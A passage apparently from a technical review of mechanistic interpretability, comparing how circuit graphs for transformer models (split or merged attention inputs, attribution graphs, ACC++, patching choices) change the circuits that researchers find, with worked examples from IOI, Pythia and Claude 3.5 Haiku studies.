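where $z^*$ is the recomputed output. The softmax runs in full during this step, so a nearly flat softmax does not hide the effect of a changed query on the head's output. The edges from earlier components into that query still use the ordinary gradient and can still have scores that are too low.

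Haklay and colleagues report about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B on IOI prompts. The GPT-2 small count is 18 times the 32,491 edges of the graph without positions. The Llama-3-8B count is 16 times that of a graph without positions if each query head has its own key and value inputs, or 32 times if query heads share them. An IOI prompt has roughly the same number of tokens for both models, so the two models' ratios should be similar, and the Llama graph probably gives each query head its own inputs.

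Summing an edge's scores across positions can distort them in two ways. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another has a total of only 5. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges with and without each distortion. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, and the bias towards widespread small effects changed 17.5%. Rankings from the same method on different samples of prompts differed by less than 4%.

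On the greater-than task, circuits with separate positions needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones to be about as faithful. Every prompt in that dataset has the same number of tokens in the same roles, so averaging scores by position is easy. For prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, which they call a schema, and the graph treats each span as one position. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject span. A search can't separate the tokens within a span, so a head with two functions inside the same span would again look like one node. Someone also has to choose the spans, although Haklay and colleagues found that a language model could do this about as well as people.

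### Speech encoders

Speech models such as HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 turn a recording into a sequence of vectors and do not predict a next token. Wei and colleagues used the same nodes, split inputs and edge formula for these models as Conmy and colleagues used for GPT-2. At the end of the graph, they replaced the logits with a small classifier for the task, such as recognizing which of 15 vowels a speaker pronounced.

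The classifier is not part of the pretrained model, so a circuit could reflect what the classifier learned rather than what the speech model does. Wei and colleagues checked this by replacing the trained classifier with a fixed random one. On the vowel task, HuBERT's circuit scored 88.0% with the random classifier and 89.2% with the trained one, which suggests the trained classifier contributed little.

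In a second control, Wei and colleagues trained masks on a network with HuBERT's structure but random weights throughout, and the resulting circuit recognized 77.3% of the vowels. Guessing would give about 7%, and the complete pretrained model with a trained classifier scored 79.8%. DiscoGP masks individual weights as well as edges, and choosing which random weights to keep can evidently train a network to do much of the task. Therefore, although the pretrained circuit scored 89.2%, its lead of about 12 percentage points over the random circuit is better evidence of what HuBERT had learned than the score itself.

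## 2024 to 2026: graphs that hold attention patterns fixed

In most of the graphs so far, a search can cut an edge into a head's query or key and then recompute where the head attends. Attribution graphs, a newer type, use the attention weights recorded on one prompt as constants, so nothing in the graph can change where a head attends.

### What remains when attention weights are constants

With constant attention weights, a head is linear, as in the 2021 work. The residual stream it reads is a sum of source outputs, so if the layer norm scale is also frozen, the head's output splits exactly into one term for each source at each position. The researcher can compute these terms without a corrupted prompt or an approximation.

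The disadvantage is that queries and keys no longer affect anything, so no edge can end at one. In GPT-2 small, 20,880 of the 32,491 edges end at a query or key, and removing them leaves 11,611. The graph with merged inputs has the same number of edges, but in the frozen graph an edge into an attention head feeds only the value.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses this prompt to illustrate what is lost when attention patterns are held fixed: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An induction head copies "Sally", which it finds because a previous-token head has added information about "Aunt" to the key at that position.

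Suppose the induction head divides its attention between "Sally" and one other token. Their scores would be equal, but the previous-token head raises the score for "Sally" by 2, giving it an attention weight of 0.88. If full attention to "Sally" would add 5 to that name's logit, the induction head adds 4.4. The frozen graph attributes all 4.4 to the "Sally" token and nothing to the previous-token head. But removing the previous-token head's output and recomputing the attention would lower the weight to 0.5 and reduce the logit by 1.9.

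### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Because single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts, the researchers replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to a recognizable concept, such as the word "digital". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

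With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and layer norm denominators. The resulting model exactly reproduces the original's outputs on that prompt.

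The graph has four types of node:

- features that are active at a given token position
- token embeddings
- reconstruction errors, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones
- the logits of likely next tokens

Attention heads are not nodes. They are part of the edges, much as MLP layers were in the path patching of Wang and colleagues. The weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

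$$\text{weight}(s \to t) = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads. If $s$ is at position $j$, $t$ is at a later position $i$, and only one attention layer lies between them, then leaving out the fixed layer norm scale,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\; e_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_s$$

Here $d_s$ is the vector that $s$ writes and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. Suppose $a_s$ is 4. One head attends with weight 0.6 and has a product $e_t^\top W_{OV}^h d_s$ of 0.5, so it contributes $4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.2$. Another head attends with weight 0.2 and has a product of −1, so it contributes −0.8. The graph combines these contributions into a single edge of 0.4 and doesn't show either head.

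When more layers lie between the features, paths can also run through several heads in a row. A backward pass that treats every non-linear step as a constant adds up all the paths at once. The weights of the edges into a feature then sum to its input before the activation threshold.

About a hundred features are active at each token position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

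One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initial letters. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on attention patterns.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku directly connects "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote saying "Sally", but it doesn't show that the preceding "Aunt" mattered. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods could explain this case, and that in many other cases the missing attention information makes their graphs "essentially useless". When they test a graph by changing features in the original model, they again keep the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can pass the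 test even if the same change would normally change where a head attends.

### Keeping the query and key as destinations

A year earlier, in March 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team had released *Transformer Debugger*, a tool for small language models that uses a different graph. Researchers can use it to investigate, for example, why a given head attends to a given token. Edges in its graph run from heads, MLP neurons and learned features to neurons, features, and the separate query, key and value of each head. Each head has a separate node for each pair of token positions, so a researcher can study only its attention from the last "Aunt" to "Sally".

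For an edge into a query, the tool estimates how much the source changes the attention weight through the query, and multiplies this by the weight's effect on the output:

$$\text{score}(s \to Q) = \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}\; s^\top \nabla_{u_Q} A_{ij}$$

Here $M$ measures the output and $u_Q$ is the query's input. Edges into keys work the same way. The formula uses the source's whole output, while EAP uses the difference between that output and the source's output in a corrupted run. The researcher can choose whether to freeze the layer norm scale.

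In the "Sally" example, the slope of the softmax at a weight of 0.88 is about 0.105. The edge from the previous-token head to the induction head's key therefore scores $2 \times 0.105 \times 5 = 1.05$, which is nonzero but too low, since the real effect is 1.9.

### Explaining attention by pairs of features

An edge into a query shows that a source affects attention, but not which part of the key it matches. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added that information to attribution graphs. They write the stream at the query position as a sum of pieces $q_m$, and the stream at the key position as a sum of pieces $k_n$. The pieces are features, a bias and a reconstruction error. The attention score then splits into one term for each pair:

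$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n q_m^\top W_{QK}\, k_n$$

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue" and later continues "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two kinds of match direct attention to "Sue". "Mary" features in the query match features in the key for a token that follows "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The mixed pairs contribute little. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

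| Query feature | Key: follows "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Removing one feature at a time reveals only the totals. If the top row were 1 and 2 and the next row 2 and 0, every total would be the same, but the head would be matching mostly unlike features. In a graph with split inputs, single edges would have the same effects on the score in both cases. To distinguish them, the researcher has to patch a query edge and a key edge together, or calculate the value for each pair directly.

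Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carry each edge, which is difficult with transcoder features because the number of head-to-head paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into features, on the residual stream at every layer, and drew edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in parallel but not in sequence. However, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so those edges describe the model less reliably away from the prompt.

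For "Aunt Sally", the new graph shows both missing steps. Some heads move information from "Aunt" to "Sally" because query features for a first name match key features for a title before a name. Other heads then attend from the last "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from Sally's keys in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They think later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves, a kind of self-repair that freezing attention hides.

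Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that decide the answer receive strong input from broadly similar features on "banana", so explaining the difference requires knowing which heads carry the edges. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in only these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18+5=23.

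They also returned to a multiple-choice question that the first attribution graphs had failed to explain, which asked for the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed little more than the letter "B" being copied from option B. The pairs show that certain heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. How the model computes those features remains unclear, because reconstruction errors hide much of the input to them.

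These pairs explain a token's attention score, but its attention weight can also rise because the scores of other tokens fall, and finding which of those tokens matter still takes manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues also left the effect of token position on induction for later work. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers a related graph for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention features are nodes and each node lists the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention.

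### ACC++: tracing why each head attends

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ that traces attention weights without training any features. It builds on attention-causal communication (ACC), an earlier method by two of the same researchers. ACC++ needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each head among them that attends strongly from one position to another, it does the following:

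1. It divides the stream at the query position into the outputs of earlier components.
2. It divides each output further, using the singular value decomposition $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. Each $u_k$ is a direction in the query's input that the head compares with a direction $v_k$ in the key's input. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.
3. It ranks the pieces by their estimated effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
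4. It removes pieces in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. Each removed piece becomes an edge.

ACC++ repeats these steps for the key, then traces every earlier head it has found. For IOI, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 divided by the number of positions the head can attend to, which is about 0.17 for 15 positions. A lower threshold gives a larger graph.

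The resulting circuits are small, averaging 154 edges in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma 2 2B on IOI, compared with 639 and 7,086, respectively, for ACC. They also differ between prompts. Name mover head 9.9 takes part whether the correct name comes first or second, but it receives different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it finds "Kelly" partly through a signal that marks the second item of a pair. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals from examples of text, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

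ACC++ traces why a head attends to a position, but not what the head copies from there. An attribution graph has the opposite gap. For "Aunt Sally", the ACC++ trace could include the previous-token head's effect on the induction head's key, but not the link from "Sally" to the induction head's value. In the IOI circuit, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 act mainly through the values of the S-inhibition heads, and ACC++ has no edges for that effect. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer's output.

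### What the 10,296 edges include

Franco and colleagues give 10,296 as the number of possible edges in GPT-2 small. Their formula is

$$\frac{L(H+1)(L-1)H}{2} = \frac{12 \times 13 \times 11 \times 12}{2} = 12 \times 13 \times 66$$

The 66 is the number of ways to pair an earlier layer with a later one. For each pair of layers, the formula matches 12 heads in one layer with 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in the other. The formula doesn't show the direction of these connections, but because ACC++ doesn't trace the inputs to MLPs, the 13 components must be the sources and the 12 heads the destinations.

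This interpretation agrees with the graph with merged inputs:

| Edges in GPT-2 small with merged inputs | Number | Included in 10,296 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier heads and MLP layers → heads | 10,296 | yes |
| Embedding → heads | 144 | no |
| All earlier sources → MLP layers | 1,014 | no |
| All sources → final residual stream | 157 | no |
| Total | 11,611 | |

The count of 10,296 is lower than the number of edges that ACC++ can return. ACC++ includes edges from the embedding and to the logits in its traces, and it treats effects on the query and key separately. Counting those gives $2 \times (10{,}296 + 144) + 157 = 21{,}037$. Each node in a trace is also tied to a token position, which neither total reflects. Dividing the 154 edges of an average IOI circuit by 10,296 therefore does not give a percentage comparable to ACDC's.

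The low count doesn't affect the comparisons between prompts, because Franco and colleagues divide the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either one. Edges that appear in neither circuit aren't counted.

### A small graph with both halves of attention

A graph can split the copied information by source, as an attribution graph does, and still have edges into queries and keys. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) drew one for a two-layer model with one attention block and one MLP in each layer. The graph has 15 edges when each block is a single node, and 23 when it also shows the steps inside attention.

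| Destination | Edges, whole blocks | Edges, attention steps drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | 1 | 2 |
| MLP 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention 2 | 3 | 6 |
| MLP 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Output | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 23 |

Each attention block now has a query and a key as destinations, so the three sources before attention 2 send it six edges instead of three. The graph has no edges into the value because it splits the output of attention 2 into three terms, which hold what the block copies from the embedding, attention 1 and MLP 1. MLP 2 and the model's output receive these terms along separate edges. The terms sum to the output of attention 2 because Gibson and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed along this path and reuse the layer norm variance from the unpatched run. When they patch an edge into a query or key, they recompute the attention weights.

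A graph with ordinary split inputs would also have 23 edges, since its five destinations receive $3 + 2 + 9 + 4 + 5$ edges, but the equal totals are a coincidence. In that graph, patching the edge from MLP 1 to the value of attention 2 changes what both MLP 2 and the output receive. In the graph of Gibson and colleagues, a researcher can change only what the output receives.

The researchers trained the model on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. To trace a circuit, they replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over a batch of sequences and measured the change in the predictions. A model trained on 1,024 different chains learned a form of induction in which the query, key and value of the second attention block all depend mainly on MLP 1.

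A model trained on only 32 chains had memorized them. Its second attention block also copies information from MLP 1, but averages over the whole sequence to identify which chain generated it. When Gibson and colleagues patched this average from one sequence into another, the model predicted the next state using the rules of the chain that generated the first sequence.

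## 2024 to 2026: experiments on how the graph changes the circuit found

Researchers studying the same behaviour in the same model can find different circuits because their graphs, search methods or replacement values differ. Since 2024, several experiments have changed one of these at a time. Some of the differences between circuits come from the graph, while others appear even when researchers run the same search twice on the same graph.

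Miller and colleagues identify six choices in any test of a circuit: how detailed the graph is; whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to patch in; which token positions to patch; which direction to patch in; and whether to patch the circuit itself or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

### The IOI circuit scored again

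Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of edges between particular heads, but they got their score of 87% by testing nodes, which also kept edges outside that description. Miller and colleagues patched every edge outside the description, and the score rose substantially. When they also kept each edge only at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score over prompts was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model does.

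This last version is closest to what Wang and colleagues described. The aim is to match the model, so a score far above 100% counts against the description, just as a score far below it does.

Other changes to the test also moved the score:

| Change to the test | What it alters | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch edges instead of nodes | Graph | Substantially higher |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Graph | Lower |
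| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Replacement value | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Replacement value | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin with the repeated name | Prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Calculation | Substantially higher |

The third effect was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The last effect comes only from whether one averages before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. Suppose the circuit's logit differences are 3 and 2 on two prompts where the full model's are 4 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

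Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more circuits. They scored the docstring circuit by how often the correct variable name had the highest logit. When the patched-in values came from other prompts, patching edges gave a much lower score than patching nodes, the opposite of the IOI result.

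The other circuit comes from Pythia-2.8B and recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. For this circuit, only the choice of replacement value mattered. Averages carry no information about the sport, so a model patched everywhere with them guesses correctly about a third of the time. With values from a corrupted prompt, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, because that prompt always names a player of a different sport and pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The original study was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute it.

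### Keeping every outgoing edge of a source

Makou and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same circuits on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random ones. They drew the words from four groups, ranging from rarer to more common, and added a control that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

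Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the search chose, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any source with at least one chosen edge. The edge counts in the study match a graph with merged inputs and parallel blocks. In such a graph, a layer-0 head of Pythia-1.4B has 392 outgoing edges, and source-level scoring keeps all of them if the search chooses any one.

The largest difference was in Pythia-1.4B, where accuracy rose from about 12% at edge level to 97% at source level. In Pythia-70M, it rose by 22 percentage points. For each model, both tests used the same search and replacement value, so the whole difference comes from which edges stayed clean.

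However, these figures describe a deliberately incomplete circuit, containing only the edges that appeared in all five conditions. The complete circuits for Pythia-1.4B averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level scoring could raise that average by at most 12 points. The 85-point figure shows that scoring partial circuits by their sources can be misleading, but it doesn't mean that published circuits are generally overrated by that much.

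### Why extra edges raise one score and lower the other

Source-level scoring of the Pythia circuits and node patching of the IOI circuit both keep more edges than the circuit specifies. This raised the score for the Pythia circuits and lowered it for the IOI circuit. A small example shows how both can happen.

Suppose a circuit includes source A and head B but omits the edge from A to B. A adds 3 to the logit difference directly. If A's input to B makes B subtract 1, the full model's logit difference is 2. A node test keeps the omitted edge and gets 2, or 100% of the full model's value, while an edge test removes it and gets 3, or 150%. If A's input makes B add 1 instead, the full model's logit difference is 4 and the edge test still gets 3, or 75%.

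Accuracy behaves differently because it can't exceed 100% and a correct answer stays correct when its lead grows. On prompts the model already gets right, removing an edge that opposes the answer doesn't change accuracy, but removing helpful edges can lower it. The copying task uses accuracy, and the partial circuits had lost many helpful edges. The docstring metric is also a form of accuracy, which is consistent with the lower score there when Miller and colleagues patched edges using values from other prompts.

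For IOI, the omitted links must on balance reduce the model's preference for the correct name. The links from the name movers to the negative name movers in later layers may be responsible, since the edge list of Conmy and colleagues contains none of them. If the negative heads respond to a name that earlier heads are promoting, cutting those links would weaken that response and raise the logit difference. This is a guess, since Miller and colleagues did not test single links in this way.

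### An edge that carries only position

The replacement value can also determine whether an edge belongs to a circuit. The clearest case is a tiny transformer that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A compiler called Tracr generated its weights from a short program. For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. Only the input, the MLP in layer 0, head 1.0 and the output take part in the computation.

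The edge from the input to head 1.0 supplies only token positions. It is necessary when its values are replaced with zeros but unnecessary when they are replaced with values from another prompt, even though the graph and the model are the same in both cases. According to Miller and colleagues, the correct circuit includes the edge if working out positions is part of the task and excludes it if the task takes positions for granted.

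A graph with separate token and position nodes would split this edge in two. If the search replaced activations with zeros, it would keep the position edge and drop the token edge, so the circuit would show what head 1.0 needs from the input. If it used values from an ordinary corrupted prompt instead, it would drop both edges. Separate nodes make the circuit more informative, but they leave open whether it should include position.

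Randomising the position embeddings in the corrupted run would make position differ between the two runs, so patching the edge would disrupt the head and the search would have to keep it. With a single input node, the search would keep the combined edge, and the circuit would not show that only its position half mattered. Separate nodes would let the search keep only the position edge. A position node makes sense only in models that add position embeddings to the stream, as GPT-2 does. Pythia and Llama put position information into the queries and keys inside each head, so no edge carries it.

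Whether a method scored nodes or edges also affected how well it did on such models. Conmy and colleagues had compared three methods, two of which score nodes. To turn those scores into a circuit, they kept every edge between two important nodes. This wrongly includes an edge when both nodes matter but the edge between them does not. Miller and colleagues changed both methods to score edges and also corrected the reference circuit. All three methods then scored perfectly, but the scores reflect both changes, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

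### Different circuits from the same graph

The 75 copying circuits differed widely even where the graph was the same. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same group of words shared on average 38.5% of the edges found in either, compared with 36.6% for two circuits for different groups. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so one might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

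Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for five conditions performed nearly the same function, although they looked specialised. When the edges found for only one condition were added to the edges found for all five, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did on that condition. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only the edges common to all five.

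A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained on an edge's own condition. It shrank to at most 1.2 points when the researchers patched with zeros. They attribute the advantage to the replacement value, but patching with zeros also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, so those models could show little advantage.

One experiment tested whether the method could find a real difference, using small transformers trained on two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

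The search method mattered more than the words. At the same circuit size on Pythia-1.4B, ACDC's circuits reached 88% accuracy and EAP-IG's reached 2%. The two methods' circuits shared 28% of their edges. EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to reach 60% accuracy.

Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot rule out that two groups of words use the same edge at different positions, because the graph combines all token positions and the circuits would look the same. With merged inputs, the circuits would also look the same if one group used an edge for a head's query and the other used it for the key.

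Chen and colleagues went further and searched deliberately for circuits that differ. Their two IOI sheaves, with 96 edges in common, came from DiscoGP on GPT-2 small with split inputs and zeros as the replacement. After the first run had found a set of edges $R$, they added a penalty to the next run:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the estimated probability of keeping edge $e$, so training penalizes each reused edge. On the other tasks tested, pairs of sheaves shared between 5% and 11% of their edges and scored above 91%.

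The two IOI sheaves shared 96 edges despite the penalty, while two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges would share about 46. The researchers nevertheless describe this overlap as close to chance. The second sheaf works when it runs alone, but when they removed the first sheaf's edges and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges were still in place. This also suggests that the shared edges matter.

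Repeating the search 20 times gave sheaves of about 930 edges each, with only 11 edges common to all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and the 11 edges alone solved over 90% of IOI prompts.

Other methods gave unstable circuits too, and here the experiments separate the causes more cleanly. The researchers ran ACDC with one threshold and changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer:

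| Replacement value | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

Circuits differ within a row because of the search order and between rows because of the replacement value. Using zeros made the circuits six times as large and much less similar to each other. The choice of objective had a similar effect on Edge Pruning. The two least similar IOI circuits shared 34% of their edges when the objective was to match the model's full output distribution, but only 6% when it just rewarded the correct answer.

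Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, several circuits with little overlap must exist. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, a large graph has so many subsets of edges that some nearly disjoint ones add up to almost the same total. When the correct answer has a large enough lead, the small remaining difference doesn't change which answer comes first. A finer graph has more subsets, so by the same argument it should have more alternative circuits. The proof leaves out layer norm and the split between query, key and value.

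### An IOI circuit with three edges

Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name on 86.7% of prompts:

1. from the input to the MLP in layer 0
2. from that MLP to the value of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The missing edges suggest why a circuit that has to find the correct name would include it. With zeros in place of everything else, the head's query and key receive no information from the prompt, so it should attend equally to every token. In the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, "John" then gets twice as much attention as "Mary" because it occurs twice. The head therefore lowers John's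 logit more, which leaves Mary's logit higher.

If this is right, the three-edge circuit solves the task by counting names, without any of the heads that find the repeated name in the full model. The circuit also depends on split inputs, so a search over a merged graph could not return it. With merged inputs, the edge from the MLP would feed the head's query and key as well as its value, and the head would no longer have to attend equally to every token.

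The metric also helps the circuit score well, because accuracy requires only that the correct name have a slightly higher logit than the incorrect one. Comparing the circuit's logit difference with the full model's could give a very different score.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the three edges are necessary by banning all of them. DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI, but it could when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks. They conclude that the three edges seem essential only because IOI combines the two orders. However, separating the orders also makes the task easier, because the correct name always comes first in one order and second in the other. A circuit can therefore succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

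Removing any one of the edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Without its edge to the output, head 10.7 can affect the answer only through the MLP in layer 10 and the components of layer 11, so it is hard to see why also cutting its value edge lowers accuracy so much.

### Heads or neurons as nodes

Li and Subramani used heads and MLP layers as nodes in one set of experiments and single MLP neurons in another, keeping the models, tasks and search methods the same. They scored every node on each of 1,000 prompts per task, using EAP-IG and RelP, a method that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For each prompt, they took the top 10% of nodes. A task's circuit consists of the nodes chosen for at least half of its prompts.

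| Nodes | Search | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra damage to its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The last column compares how much accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit and when they remove another task's. When the nodes are heads and MLP layers, the two losses are nearly the same. The difference between the two kinds of node is large under both search methods, which is good evidence that the graph affects the circuit found.

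The graphs differ in more than node size, however, because the neuron graph contains no attention heads. This may explain the one clear exception, in which removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. That result is expected if attention heads perform most of the computation for IOI.

The search method also affects which circuit is found. With heads and MLP layers as nodes, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so with these nodes, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

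In a limited test on Gemma 2 2B that used learned features as nodes, the circuits were about as specific to their task as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts. Using features therefore did not make circuits both specific and consistent.

### Another representation, and the missing comparison

A graph can also serve as input to a machine-learning model. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes information between linked nodes, to predict the edges of a circuit. They used small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the correct circuits were available. They trained the network on 25 model-task pairs, then used it to score the edges in 16 new pairs.

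One experiment compared the ordinary graph with a "line graph", in which each edge of the ordinary graph becomes a node and is linked to the edges that can follow it. The version that did best in cross-validation used the line graph. On the new cases, its median area under the ROC curve was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version with all the links removed. Half of the new cases scored between 0.841 and 0.980, so the gain is small compared with the variation between cases. Because both versions score the same edges of the same transformer, the line graph makes no new circuits possible, and the gain is an effect of the search method.

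The reason for trying it applies to every graph in which edges meet. Suppose two patches change the same input by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. For small changes, the effect of both together differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately

$$\Delta_1^\top Q\, \Delta_2$$

where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the metric at that input. A score for each edge on its own omits this term, and a network that can see which edges meet might learn to estimate it.

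Tan and colleagues also trained the network in two ways that resemble split and merged inputs. One gave the query, key and value edges separate labels, but copied them from a single label for the whole head. The other combined the edges' scores into one score for the head. The final evaluation also treated each head as one destination, so a network could select the key edge instead of the query edge and still get a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether splitting the inputs gives a better circuit.

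None of these experiments changes only whether a head's inputs are split or merged. The two IOI runs of Conmy and colleagues come closest, but they differ in threshold as well as graph. A direct comparison would take little compute with EAP, because the score of a merged edge is the sum of its three split scores, so one set of gradients ranks the edges of both graphs. A researcher could then replace each merged edge with its three split edges and compare circuits of equal size, using the same prompts and replacement values.
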